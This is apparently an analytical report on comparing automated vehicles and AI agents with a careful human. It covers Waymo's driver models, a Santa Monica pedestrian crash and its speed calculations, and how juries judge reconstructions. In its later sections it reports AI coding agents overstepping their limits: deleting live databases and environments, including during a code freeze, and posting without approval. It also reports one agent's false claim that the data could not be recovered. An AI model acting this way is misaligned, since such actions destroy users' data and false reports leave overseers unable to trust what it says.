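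Once the model reacts, it reaches its maximum braking of 8.3 metres per second squared (m/s²), about 0.85 g, in under 0.3 seconds. It can also swerve. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) explains that Waymo simulates braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, and counts whichever turns out best. This gives the model an advantage over a real driver, who has to choose without knowing the outcome.

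*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026), which Waymo first released in 2022, used reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, to compare Waymo's car with NIEON, a model of an attentive, unimpaired human driver. In 16 simulations, another road user's sudden move forced the Waymo car into a conflict. The car avoided 12 of the collisions and NIEON avoided ten. The car reduced the risk of serious injury by 93 percent, compared with 84 percent for NIEON.

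The difference is only two collisions, and all four researchers worked for Waymo, which also supplied the simulator. But some of their choices put the car at a disadvantage, such as assuming that every part of its software ran unusually slowly.

A more important limitation is that NIEON takes over only when the conflict begins. Until then, it has the same position and speed as the Waymo car. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge this. They wanted to measure emergency reactions separately from what they call conflict avoidance, which includes keeping a safe distance, obeying the speed limit and allowing for blocked views. The comparison therefore leaves out any advantage a human would have gained by approaching more slowly.

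Waymo also uses NIEON as a pass mark for new software. According to Kusano and colleagues, the car must do at least as well as the model within each group of similar scenarios, though not necessarily in every scenario. Waymo can make the test harder by lowering the intercept, which is similar to choosing faster-reacting people as the standard. It uses a faster-reacting human for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for those with vehicles. The phrase "an attentive human driver" therefore doesn't specify a reaction time, and anyone who relies on the model in a dispute should state which reaction time they used.

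### The drivers in UN and British rules

UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, contains two models of a "competent and careful" driver. They help regulators decide whether a human could have prevented a collision in three motorway situations: another car cuts in, the car ahead changes lane and reveals a slower one, or the car ahead brakes. In both models, the driver can brake but not steer.

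In the first model, the simulated driver reacts to a cut-in when the other car moves more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking, during which their own car travels about 31 metres at 60 mph. The driver then brakes only if a collision is less than two seconds away, and the braking reaches 7.6 m/s² after a further 0.6 seconds.

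The second, the Fuzzy Safety Model, predicts both cars' paths and brakes in proportion to the threat, at up to 4 m/s² when the risk is moderate and up to 6 m/s² when a collision is imminent.

A separate clause sets out which collisions the automated system must avoid. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) models that clause as a reaction time of 0.35 seconds followed by braking at 6 m/s². Under this model, the system has to react more than three times as fast as the first human model but doesn't have to brake as hard.

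Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government's safety principles to aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, but it gives no figures and doesn't say how to measure this. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) describes a careful driver as one who recognises risks in good time, and a competent driver as one who handles the car well once a situation is critical.

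A driver can be competent without being careful, and most tests measure only competence. *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving* (Reddy, Nassif and colleagues, 2024) criticises existing simulation tests for concentrating on collision avoidance. It outlines a framework for judging the whole of a vehicle's driving, under which a car could do badly without hitting anyone.

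### Checking the models against real drivers

The two UN models went into the regulation without any published test of how they behave in real emergencies. *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) reports such a test, using data from SHRP2, a study in which more than 3,000 American volunteers drove cars fitted with cameras and radar.

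The researchers selected 38 near-crashes in which another car had cut in sharply and the driver had braked in time, excluding cases where distraction played a part. They then removed the driver's braking from the data, kept the car at a constant speed and let each model take over. Without any braking, 24 of the 38 would have ended in a collision.

| | First model | Fuzzy Safety Model |
|---|---|---|
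| Cases in which it braked | 34 of 38 | 38 of 38 |
| Typical timing compared with the human | 0.5 seconds later | 0.7 seconds earlier |
| Collisions | 3 | 0 |

The first model crashed when the other car moved sideways quickly, because its delay is the same however urgent the situation. The second often braked too readily. In five cases it braked more than two seconds before the human did, and once it reacted to a car two lanes away.

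Two-thirds of the volunteers were under 35, and Olleja and colleagues think the sample is closer to average or slightly worse drivers than to careful ones. A model of a careful driver should therefore have braked somewhat earlier than most of the volunteers, though not at every small movement in the next lane. In the journal version, Olleja and colleagues recommend adding some measure of urgency to the models.

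These errors could decide a case. A manufacturer would prefer the first model, because a driver who reacts slowly makes more collisions look unpreventable. An injured person would prefer the second, which may avoid a crash by braking for a slight drift that a reasonable driver would ignore. A court shouldn't assume that a model drives competently and carefully just because a regulation describes it that way.

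NIEON's timing is better grounded in this respect because it comes from real emergencies and varies with urgency. But Waymo developed NIEON and uses it to judge its own cars, so it needs a similar test by outsiders. The UN models can't replace it in most city crashes because they don't cover pedestrians.

### The Santa Monica collision

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned left onto 24th Street. Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one by the right rear door, on the side away from the Waymo car. She went towards the front of her vehicle and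 crossed quickly between it and the large SUV ahead.

The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph in daylight on a dry road. It braked and hit her near its front right headlight. She fell, walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries. A Waymo remote assistance worker in Michigan contacted the emergency services.

The speed limit there was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school limit had ended only about 40 feet earlier. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* concluded that the car had probably been speeding moments before the crash. The published facts don't establish this. If the girl appeared about five metres before the point of impact, the car was by then about seven metres past the end of the 15 mph stretch. It could have left that stretch at 15 mph and reached 17 mph with gentle acceleration of 0.9 m/s². The car's recorded speed would show whether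 it had been speeding.

NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the document that opened the regulator's investigation, mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. It describes the girl running from behind a double-parked SUV, whereas the NTSB describes a queue at a stop sign. This matters because a double-parked car outside a school is a clearer warning than a queued one that a child may be getting out. NHTSA is examining whether the Waymo car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the children nearby.

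Neither agency appears to have published final findings. The NTSB's account, dated 3 March 2026, is preliminary and doesn't give a probable cause.

Waymo says its car did better than a person would have. Axios' *Robot vs. human* reports the company's claim that the car braked as soon as it detected the girl and slowed from 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. According to Waymo's computer modelling, a fully attentive human in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. If both figures are right, the difference matters, because a car at 14 mph has more than five times the kinetic energy it has at 6 mph.

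Koopman disputes the comparison rather than the figures. He argues in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that a careful and competent driver would have slowed down before the girl was visible, because it is normal for children to appear from between vehicles during school dropoff on a Friday. He also told Axios that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records, which suggests that reaction speed is only part of good driving.

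### Calculating the impact speeds

The speed at impact follows from a standard formula:

v² = v₀² − 2a(d − v₀t)

Here v is the speed at impact, v₀ the starting speed, a the braking rate, d the distance to the girl when she came into view and t the delay before braking. During the delay, the car covers v₀t without slowing, which leaves d − v₀t for braking. If the right-hand side is zero or negative, the car stops in time.

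Neither Waymo's reported claim nor the NTSB's account gives the distance, delays or braking rate. This example assumes a distance of 5.1 metres, braking at 7 m/s², and a delay of 0.2 seconds for the car and 0.5 seconds for the human, which roughly reproduce the two claimed impact speeds. For simplicity, it also assumes that the braking takes full effect at once.

At 17 mph, or 7.6 metres per second, the Waymo car travels about 1.5 metres before braking, which leaves 3.6 metres for braking. If v is the speed at impact, v² is 57.8 − 50.1 = 7.7, so the car hits the girl at 2.8 metres per second, or about 6 mph. The human driver travels 3.8 metres before braking, which leaves 1.3 metres. Then v² is 57.8 − 18.2 = 39.6, so the car hits her at 6.3 metres per second, or 14 mph.

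The results change considerably at lower starting speeds:

| Driver | Starting speed | Delay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo car | 17 mph | 0.2 s | Hits her at 6 mph |
| Attentive human | 17 mph | 0.5 s | Hits her at 14 mph |
| Waymo car | 15 mph | 0.2 s | Stops 0.5 metres short |
| Attentive human | 15 mph | 0.5 s | Hits her at 10 mph |
| Attentive human | 12 mph | 0.5 s | Stops 0.4 metres short |

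The car can stop in time from a starting speed of up to about 16 mph, and the human from up to about 12.6 mph. Waymo's quicker reaction therefore lets it approach a little over 3 mph faster and still stop. A driver who approached 5 mph more slowly would more than make up for that difference.

Other assumptions fit Waymo's figures equally well. If the delay before braking was 0.5 seconds for the Waymo vehicle and 0.8 seconds for the human, the girl must have been about 7.4 metres away to produce the same impact speeds. A human starting at 12 mph would need about 6.3 metres to stop, so they would still avoid her. If braking is at 7 m/s² and a human starting at 17 mph hits her at 14 mph, a human starting at 12 mph avoids her for any human delay longer than about a third of a second.

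The formula is less reliable where the girl's movement matters, because it treats her as standing still in the car's path. She was crossing from the car's left and the right side of its front hit her, so she had almost cleared it. A car that arrived a few tenths of a second later might have missed her without stopping. A slower-reacting human at 17 mph would have arrived about 0.2 seconds earlier and might have hit her nearer the middle of the car's front. An investigator needs her position at each moment to work out how a different arrival time would have changed the collision.

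### Where the comparison begins

If the comparison begins when the girl appears, both drivers start at 17 mph and the Waymo car does better. If it begins when the car turns into 24th Street, the human can choose a different speed, and someone who chose 12 mph would probably not have hit her. Koopman suggests that Waymo's public position follows the NIEON approach, which only allows the first comparison.

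Waymo's own research supports the view that early caution matters. The company reports that, in its simulations of the Chandler crashes, its car prevented more than half of the potentially avoidable fatal collisions without any urgent manoeuvre, for example by slowing to let another vehicle turn.

The reasoning behind NIEON also partly supports him. Engström and colleagues measure response time from the moment of surprise, and they define surprise relative to what the driver expected. A driver who has just passed a crossing guard and a line of parents' cars may half expect a child to run out, and would probably drive more slowly and react sooner than one who expected an empty road. Choosing the comparator therefore includes choosing what the modelled human expected.

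The weak point in Koopman's argument is that nobody has shown how slowly a careful driver would have gone. The 12 mph above is an assumption, and 17 mph is well below the 25 mph limit. After a child has been hit, almost any speed looks too fast. Koopman acknowledges he doesn't know whether the car had adapted its driving to the situation.

Investigators could look for evidence of how careful drivers normally drive on that street. Kusano and colleagues mention that Waymo's vehicles record the behaviour of surrounding traffic, so the company may have measurements of how fast people drive past the school at drop-off time. These would be a better starting point than a figure chosen after the crash, although the measurements would include careless drivers, and a court might decide that even the typical driver there goes too fast.

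A fair report would include a comparison from each starting point. The first would show how well the car handled the emergency, and the second would show whether it should have been going that fast when the emergency began.

### What the recorder has to keep

For the second comparison, an investigator needs to know which hazards a driver could have seen well before the girl appeared: the other children, the crossing guard, the school signs, any double-parked vehicles and any doors that opened. At 17 mph, a car covers only 53 metres in seven seconds, so the images required by the draft UN rules might show the queue but not the school entrance or the guard. A minute of images would probably include the passenger drop-off and the turn into 24th Street.

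The recorder should also preserve the data needed to reconstruct sight lines. A robotaxi's roof sensors may have a clear view over an ordinary car that would block a seated driver's view. To work out when a human driver could first have seen the girl, investigators need the images and the position and height of each vehicle in the queue. Images alone can mislead, as the dark video of the Tempe crash did. Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA safety adviser, told Axios that Waymo should release its video, including what the child was doing before she emerged. The school's surveillance camera may show part of this from another angle.

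The reason for the car's speed matters as much as the speed itself. The car might have been travelling at 17 mph because the software had slowed it for the queue and the children, or because it was still accelerating towards 25 mph after the turn. A speed curve alone may not show which. The recorder should therefore store the software's target speed, the speed limit from its map, and any reduction it applied for hidden areas or nearby pedestrians. A target of 25 mph with no such reduction would be strong evidence for Koopman's criticism. If the software had held the car to 17 mph, the argument would be over whether that was slow enough.

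For the first comparison, the recorded times of detection and braking need to be accurate to a few hundredths of a second, because at this distance small differences in timing greatly change the speed of impact. On the assumptions above, a human who reacted in 0.4 seconds instead of 0.5 would have hit her at 12 mph instead of 14, and one who took 0.6 seconds would have hit her at almost 16.

### Crash rates and a single crash

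Companies often answer criticism of one crash by pointing to their overall record, and Waymo's is good. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas of Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68 percent fewer than the human drivers' 4.06. The data cover 2021 to 2024 and exclude motorways.

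Crashes involving automated vehicles and human drivers are hard to compare because they are reported differently. Robotaxi companies had to report even trivial contact, while people don't tell the police about many real crashes. The researchers read the companies' descriptions of 736 incidents and kept the roughly one-fifth that they judged a reasonable person would have reported. That judgement is subjective, but earlier studies using other methods reached similar conclusions.

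The average is much weaker evidence about the risk to children near schools. Waymo's largest advantages included rarely hitting the car in front and having few crashes that involved no other vehicle. The data contain only one reportable Waymo collision with a pedestrian. Waymo's estimated pedestrian crash rate was 76 percent below the human rate, but the plausible range runs from 97 percent below to 69 percent above.

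Teoh and colleagues also warn that a lower crash rate than humans doesn't make a robotaxi service "safe", because the human rate covers drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers.

Even a perfectly measured crash rate couldn't show whether a car drove properly on a particular occasion. Suppose human drivers would have had 100 crashes over a certain distance and a fleet has 32. The fleet might have avoided 68 of the human crashes and added none, or avoided 80 and added 12 that a careful person would never have had. The crash rate is the same in both cases, but the people hurt in those 12 crashes would have good reason to complain. Similarly, a court wouldn't excuse a taxi driver's carelessness because the driver had gone 30 years without an accident.

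A single bad crash is weak evidence about the whole fleet, so regulators deciding whether robotaxis should be on the road are right to look at crash rates. But investigating one incident can reveal a fault that the crash rate doesn't reflect. If the record showed that Waymo's software ignored visible children when it chose a speed, the same fault could affect all of the roughly 3,067 vehicles covered by NHTSA's investigation, even if the fleet's crash rate stayed low.

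## Comparing a software agent with a human professional

Bookkeeping, programming and purchasing have no equivalent of NIEON or the UN's driver models. A driver model can be simple because a driver in an emergency has few options, so it mostly has to predict when a person would brake and how hard. A bookkeeper who receives an unexpected invoice can pay it, put it off, phone the supplier, ask a manager or look through old orders. The sensible choice depends on the firm, the supplier and the amount. A model fitted to one firm's invoices would be little help with another firm's, and even less with a database fault.

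People also work far more slowly than agents. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, in nine seconds, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. On the road, a human driver would have the same time to respond to a hazard as the machine. In an office, the investigator has to decide how much time to allow the imagined human. A programmer with nine seconds would probably do nothing, while one with an afternoon might ask a colleague. The fairest allowance is probably the time the task normally takes a person.

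Agents and human professionals also differ in their permissions and information. The PocketOS agent used a root API token, a credential with very broad access that a new contractor might never have had. Comparing the agent with a contractor who has the token tests judgement, while comparing it with one who doesn't tests the decision to let the agent have the token. A bookkeeper who has dealt with Northgate for ten years might also notice that an email doesn't sound like them, while the agent has only its model input.

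### Where a human standard can come from

Without a ready-made model, investigators have to gather evidence of what competent people do. They can look at professional custom and written procedures, call expert witnesses, or ask a panel of practitioners.

Courts usually start with custom when judging ordinary care, but it isn't the whole test. CALI's *Negligence*, a torts casebook, advises looking for a precaution the defendant could have taken and didn't, and asking whether it would have cost too much. *The Reasonable Computer* (Abbott, 2018) cites a 1947 US case in which the court weighed the burden of a precaution against the probability and gravity of the harm. If phoning Northgate takes £5 of staff time and would expose the fraud, the call is worth making whenever the chance of a fake invoice exceeds £5 ÷ £18,400, or about one in 3,700. A court could therefore find the call reasonable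 even if few bookkeepers make it. Abbott also cites *Helling v. Carey*, a 1974 case in which ophthalmologists' usual practice did not excuse a failure to test for glaucoma.

A written procedure is easier to apply. If the wholesaler's manual requires staff to phone any supplier whose bank details are new, nobody has to guess what its bookkeepers should have done. But firms write procedures for people and leave out what seems obvious, such as reading to the bottom of a page. Some procedures are also stricter than what staff do in practice, so a breach doesn't prove that a careful person would have acted differently.

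An expert witness can explain what the procedure leaves out. But each side picks its own expert, the expert normally knows the outcome, and one person's opinion can't show how views differ across the profession.

A practitioner panel deals with these problems better. The investigator shows a group of working bookkeepers or engineers the record up to the decision, hides the outcome, and asks each separately what they would do next. Hiding the outcome reduces hindsight bias, the tendency to see a known result as predictable. The answers also show what proportion of practitioners would take each action. That information was missing in the San Francisco crash, where the dispute was over how many alert drivers would have slowed down early. People who know they are in an exercise may be unusually careful, so the investigator should mix the disputed case with ordinary ones.

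Each kind of evidence draws on a different part of the record:

| Evidence of the human standard | What it needs from the recorder |
|---|---|
| Professional custom | The circumstances that custom depends on: the amount, the supplier's history, any change of bank details, and the options open to the agent |
| Written procedures | The version in force that day, and whether it was in the model input |
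| Expert testimony | The complete trace, including the parts that neither side wants to emphasise |
| Practitioner panel | The rendered view, the model input, the tools and permissions, all cut off cleanly at the moment of decision |

The hardest requirement is to exclude everything added after the agent acted, because a later edit to a saved page would give the panel information that the agent never had.

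### Finishing the invoice case

Suppose the examiner in the Northgate dispute recruits 60 bookkeepers and divides them at random into two groups of 30. Each bookkeeper works through 20 invoices, including the fake one. One group gets the rendered view, with the directory page in a scrollable window of the usual size. The other gets only the agent's truncated model input. Both groups have the same instructions and the same £20,000 limit, and both can ask the manager. The table repeats the figures from the agent's replays for comparison. Those figures and the bookkeepers' are invented.

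| Directory page | Bookkeepers who would phone Northgate | Replays in which the agent held back |
|---|---|---|
| Whole page, with the warning | 24 of 30 (80%) | 19 of 20 (95%) |
| First 4,000 characters only | 9 of 30 (30%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |

The gap between the two groups of bookkeepers measures how much the missing text mattered to people. It is 50 percentage points, with a plausible range of about 25 to 67, and chance alone would produce a gap this large only about once in 5,000 tries. Most careful people would have caught the fraud from the page on the screen but missed it from the text the model received. This points to a fault in the agent's input, and so to the scaffold's 4,000-character limit.

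The examiner looks for a fault in the agent's judgement by comparing the agent with the bookkeepers who had the same text. Both held back 30 percent of the time, so there is no sign that the agent was less careful. If 24 of the 30 bookkeepers had phoned even with the truncated text, the same replays would have suggested poor judgement, because most people would have been suspicious of something the agent let pass. If only nine had phoned in each group, the warning would have made no difference to people, and the scaffold's limit would only weakly explain why the agent fell short of human care.

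The samples are too small to show that the two rates match closely. The plausible range is 17 to 48 percent for the bookkeepers and 15 to 52 percent for the agent, so the real difference could be 20 points or more. The two columns also count slightly different things. An agent that queried the invoice with the manager counts as holding back, but a bookkeeper who would have done the same instead of phoning doesn't. The two sides should agree on a single definition before the exercise, such as "did not pay without checking further".

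Part of the 50-point gap might also come from the format, since the model input lacks the bold type and layout that bookkeepers are used to. To test this, a third group of 30 could see the first 4,000 characters displayed as a normal page. If about nine of them also phoned, the missing warning would explain nearly all of the gap. A record of scrolling would show whether the six people who had the whole page but didn't phone reached the third screenful.

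Even a perfect match wouldn't prove that the payment was reasonable, because the panel shows only what practitioners would do, and the court still has to decide whether that is good enough. If one in every 3,700 such invoices is fake, the phone call pays for itself, so the 21 bookkeepers who wouldn't have made it may all have been too lax.

### When a company says a human could have done it

In mid-December 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had a 13-hour interruption to a service that shows customers their spending. The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* attributed it to Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent. According to the newspaper's four unnamed sources, engineers had let Kiro make certain changes, and it decided the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment".

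Amazon replied that the cause was a misconfigured role (a set of permissions) and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool "or manual action". The interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and no customer had contacted the company about it. An AWS spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

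Amazon is very probably right that an engineer with the same permissions could have deleted the same environment. People at Amazon have caused bigger failures by hand. *Here's Why Amazon's Cloud Suffered a Meltdown This Week* (King, 2017) reported that a typo had disrupted numerous companies' services. But unlike a typo, which is an error of execution, deleting a live environment on purpose is an error of decision. The broad permissions explain how Kiro was able to delete the environment, not why it chose to. Amazon's statement doesn't address whether a competent engineer would have made that choice.

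A panel of engineers from outside the team could compare Kiro's conduct with a human's by saying what they would have done at the step where Kiro decided to delete the environment. They would need a record of the task as the engineer set it and the model input at that step, including anything that marked the environment as live. The record would also need to show Kiro's authorisation settings, who changed them, and each approval, along with the screen that accompanied it. Amazon wrote an internal report on the incident but never released it, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*.

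For a fair comparison, the panel should include pairs of engineers, with one proposing a fix and the other reviewing it. Employees told the Financial Times that a change like Kiro's would normally have needed a second person's approval, but that none was required in this case. If one engineer in ten would propose deletion and one reviewer in five would approve it, only about one pair in 50 would have done what Kiro did. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

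Amazon said that in a March 2026 incident on its retail website, an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI tool "inferred from an outdated internal wiki". As in the invoice case, the tool may have reasoned sensibly from a bad page. A recorder would need to keep the wiki page as the tool received it, including any date of last revision, and the advice as the engineer saw it. One panel could then judge the tool's conclusion and another the engineer's decision to follow it. The original record matters all the more because internal accounts can change. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that someone deleted a reference to "GenAI-assisted changes" from a document before a meeting about the outages. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code.

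Meta made the same kind of argument that month. An engineer asked an internal agent to analyse a colleague's technical question, and the agent posted its answer on a company forum without approval. Another employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and for almost two hours staff had access to data they weren't authorised to see. In The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), a Meta spokesperson said the agent had only given bad advice, as a human could have done. The Verge replied that a human might have tested the answer first. A panel could check this directly if the recorder had kept the question and the tools the agent had for testing an answer. The unapproved posting would have to be judged separately, by what the agent's instructions and settings allowed.

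### Replit's deleted database

Replit, whose AI agent builds software from plain-English requests, didn't use this defence. In July 2025 its agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. Nolan (2025) reported in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database* that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. The case is still a good test of the method because it isn't obvious how much of the blame belongs to the agent.

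SaaStr's account makes the agent look very careless, but whether it was depends on what was in the model input when it issued the command. The database held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies, and Lemkin's side had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters not to change anything. Nearly any human developer who had read even one of those warnings would have stopped. But the project had gone on for over 100 hours, and scaffolds often shorten or summarise long conversations. The agent's judgement was at fault if the warnings were still in the input, but if the scaffold had dropped them, a panel of developers looking at the same input might well have gone ahead.

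The agent may also have had no way to tell that the data were live. Replit used a single database for testing and for real customers, and SaaStr admits it hadn't realised this. Just before the deletion, the agent's queries had returned no results. A developer who believed this was an empty test database might have cleared it without hesitation, although that would also have violated the freeze.

Afterwards, the agent told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, which was false. Masad said the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*. That explains why the agent didn't know the data could be restored, but not why it said recovery was impossible instead of saying it didn't know. An investigator could show developers the same input, without the documentation, and count how many say recovery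 is impossible and how many say they don't know.

Several reports repeated the agent's later statement that it had "panicked". The model input, the tool results and the exact command would be much better evidence of why it acted, and Replit would have been best placed to preserve them.

### Whether a human is the right yardstick

All these comparisons assume that an AI system should be judged against a person. Legal scholars disagree about whether it should, and the answer affects what a victim has to prove and what the recorder has to keep.

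Widen and Koopman (2023), in *Winning the Imitation Game*, argue for judging automated driving by a human standard. They want legislatures to create a legal category of "computer driver" so that an injured person could sue the manufacturer in negligence for how its system drove. The ordinary rules on shared fault would still apply. *Governing AI Agents* and *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* also draw on legal standards for people, but apply them to AI more generally.

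The best argument for the human standard is that it makes ordinary claims affordable. Koopman argues in *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts* (2023) that product liability should keep its usual role but shouldn't be the only remedy for everyday mishaps. An £18,400 payment is one such mishap. Sixty bookkeepers at £50 each would cost £3,000, probably much less than a full technical examination of the agent's design.

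The main objection is that a human standard may be too low. A bookkeeper can't reasonably check every invoice against every fraud warning the company has, but software could do it for pennies. If the law requires only what a bookkeeper would have done, a developer has little reason to add that check. Koopman and Widen partly answer this by treating the avoidance of negligent driving as one of several requirements for a safe vehicle, alongside a better overall risk record than human drivers and compliance with industry standards.

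A product-defect test would examine the design, so nobody would need to ask how bookkeepers behave. It suits the Northgate case well because the 4,000-character limit was a design choice that affected every long page. The claimant could point out that adding a one-line notice of missing text would have cost almost nothing. For this test, the scaffold's configuration and change history matter more than the rendered view.

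Against this, Abbott argues that strict liability for defective products makes suppliers pay in cases where a careful person wouldn't have to, which discourages firms from automating even when the machine is safer. If a language model makes one poor decision in a thousand, it may also be impossible to identify a defect or a better design that would have prevented that decision. In the UK, as Lavy noted, strict product liability doesn't cover pure software.

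Abbott proposes changing the legal standard in stages. First, if a supplier can show that its system is safer than a reasonable person, a court should judge what the system did under negligence, and the supplier would pay only if a person who did the same thing would have been liable. Once machines are safer than people and practical to use in their place, courts would judge people by what a machine would have done. Eventually, they would hold machines to the standard of other machines. Abbott (2020) also argues for focusing on the system's activity instead of its design in *Reasonable Robots*, a chapter in his book on AI and the law.

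Abbott's view is similar to Widen and Koopman's in that both would start by comparing the system's conduct with a person's, but they differ over who benefits. Widen and Koopman offer negligence to victims as another way to seek compensation, while Abbott offers it to suppliers as a lighter form of liability if they prove their system is safer.

Abbott's best argument rests on the number of accidents prevented. *The Reasonable Robot Standard* describes his example of a self-driving car ten times safer than a human driver. If a human would cause ten crashes over some distance, the car would cause one. Replacing the human prevents nine crashes, while making the car twice as safe prevents only half a crash. On these figures, the law should do more to get people to switch than to make the car safer.

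The argument depends on evidence that mostly doesn't exist for office work. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but that doesn't show that they are rarer. Until someone measures error rates for agents and people on comparable tasks, a supplier of bookkeeping software would struggle to qualify even for the first stage.

A standard set by other AI systems would be the easiest to test, because an examiner could send the recorded model input to several rival models and count how many pay. But she would have to choose the rivals, and models improve so quickly that an agent that was careful by the standards of the month it was installed could be careless by those of the month it paid. The rivals might also share its weaknesses. In the Northgate case they would all receive the same 4,000 characters, and if most of them paid,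 the result would not help her assess the limit that removed the warning. To test that limit, she would have to give each rival's own scaffold the full directory page, which she could do only if the recorder had saved it.

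## How judges and jurors read a reconstruction

Whichever standard a court uses, jurors seldom work from the raw record. They usually get a reconstruction, such as a video, animation, timeline or written summary made from the record, and they already know that something went wrong. Experiments show that both the format of the reconstruction and knowledge of the outcome can change people's judgements, even when the facts stay the same.

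### Knowing how it ended

Unlike a practitioner panel, jurors can't escape hindsight bias by judging the case blind, since without a loss there would be no trial.

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, measured how much this matters. They played 76 Stanford undergraduates a half-hour recording, with slides, about a city that had built a drawbridge. Keeping an operator on duty through the winter would cost $100,000 a year and could prevent a flood that would do $1 million of damage, so the operator was worth hiring if the yearly chance of such a flood was above 10 percent. One group heard the evidence as a planning meeting before any flood, and the others heard practically the same testimony as a trial after one.

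Six of the 25 planners (24 percent) would have hired the operator, but 29 of the 51 mock jurors (57 percent) held the city liable for not hiring one. The groups were small, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 51 percentage points. The students also decided alone, without deliberating as a real jury would. But later experiments on negligence have found the same pattern, and the bias tends to be larger when the harm is more severe.

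A warning from the judge didn't help. The judge cautioned some of the mock jurors about hindsight and asked them to think of ways the events could have gone differently. Of these jurors, 56 percent held the city liable, compared with 58 percent of those who heard no warning. Each group had only about 25 people, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Kamin and Rachlinski suspect that the judge asked too little of the jurors, because the studies that did reduce the bias had made people state reasons why other outcomes might have occurred. A review by Roese and Vohs (2012) also concludes that considering alternative explanations can reduce the bias. Kamin and Rachlinski suggest having jurors write such alternatives on the verdict form, but they did not test this.

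Some people would let jurors give the outcome some weight. *Hindsight Evidence*, a law review article, points out that an outcome can be evidence of how good a decision was, and that courts are inconsistent about when to consider it. If the wholesaler had paid three fake invoices in a month, that would suggest fraud was common enough to guard against. A single loss is much weaker evidence, because courts mostly see the decisions that ended badly.

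### Animations and where to stop them

Computer animation appears to make hindsight bias worse. The psychologist Neal Roese and his students found in research on traffic accidents that animation at least doubled the bias compared with text and static diagrams, according to the University of Illinois' profile *Neal J Roese*.

Stopping the animation before the crash is the obvious remedy, but it can backfire. *The Propensity Effect* (Roese, Fessel and colleagues, 2006) found that people who had watched an animation almost up to the accident were more confident that it was coming than people who had seen it happen. The researchers' explanation, quoted in *The Psychologist*, is that viewers combine the motion with a sense of where it is heading: "I just know it's headed over there". The effect did not occur with text descriptions, or when people made the judgement well before the outcome.

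So the stopping point matters a good deal. If an animation of the Tempe crash froze 1.2 seconds before impact, with the woman already in the car's path, viewers would probably think that anyone could have seen the collision coming. If it froze 5.6 seconds before impact, when the radar first detected her, they would have a real decision to judge. These experiments don't establish how many seconds are enough, but an investigator could show different groups different stopping points and compare their answers.

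Another approach is to have viewers stop the animation themselves. In *The hindsight bias in temporal predictions of animated automobile accidents*, Calvillo and Gomes told one group that some of their eight animations contained accidents, and asked them to stop each one when they were certain that an accident would occur. An investigator could mix a reconstruction of a disputed crash with uneventful drives and use the same method to estimate when an ordinary viewer recognises the danger. This would help in a case like the San Francisco collision, where the dispute was partly about when a driver should have started to worry.

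### Slow motion

Slow motion makes people feel that whoever they are watching had more time. In 2016 Eugene Caruso, Zachary Burns and Benjamin Converse tested this with surveillance footage of a real killing and a video of a football tackle. In their first four experiments, which had 1,610 participants, those who saw the slow version were more likely to think the act was intentional. The researchers also simulated 1,000 twelve-person juries, according to Chicago Booth's *Slow-Motion Video Makes Juries More Likely to Convict*. The University of Virginia reported that juries of slow-motion viewers were more than three times as likely to agree unanimously on first-degree murder.

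This ratio makes the effect on each viewer look larger than it is, because a modest shift in individual opinion can greatly change the chance of a unanimous verdict. Suppose 76 percent of people would vote for first-degree murder after watching at normal speed and 84 percent after watching in slow motion. The chance that 12 randomly chosen jurors would all vote that way would rise from about 4 percent to 12 percent.

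The bias persisted even when viewers knew how much time had passed, so putting a clock on the screen isn't enough to remove it. In four more experiments with 2,737 participants, showing both speeds reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it, according to the abstract in Medical Xpress (2016).

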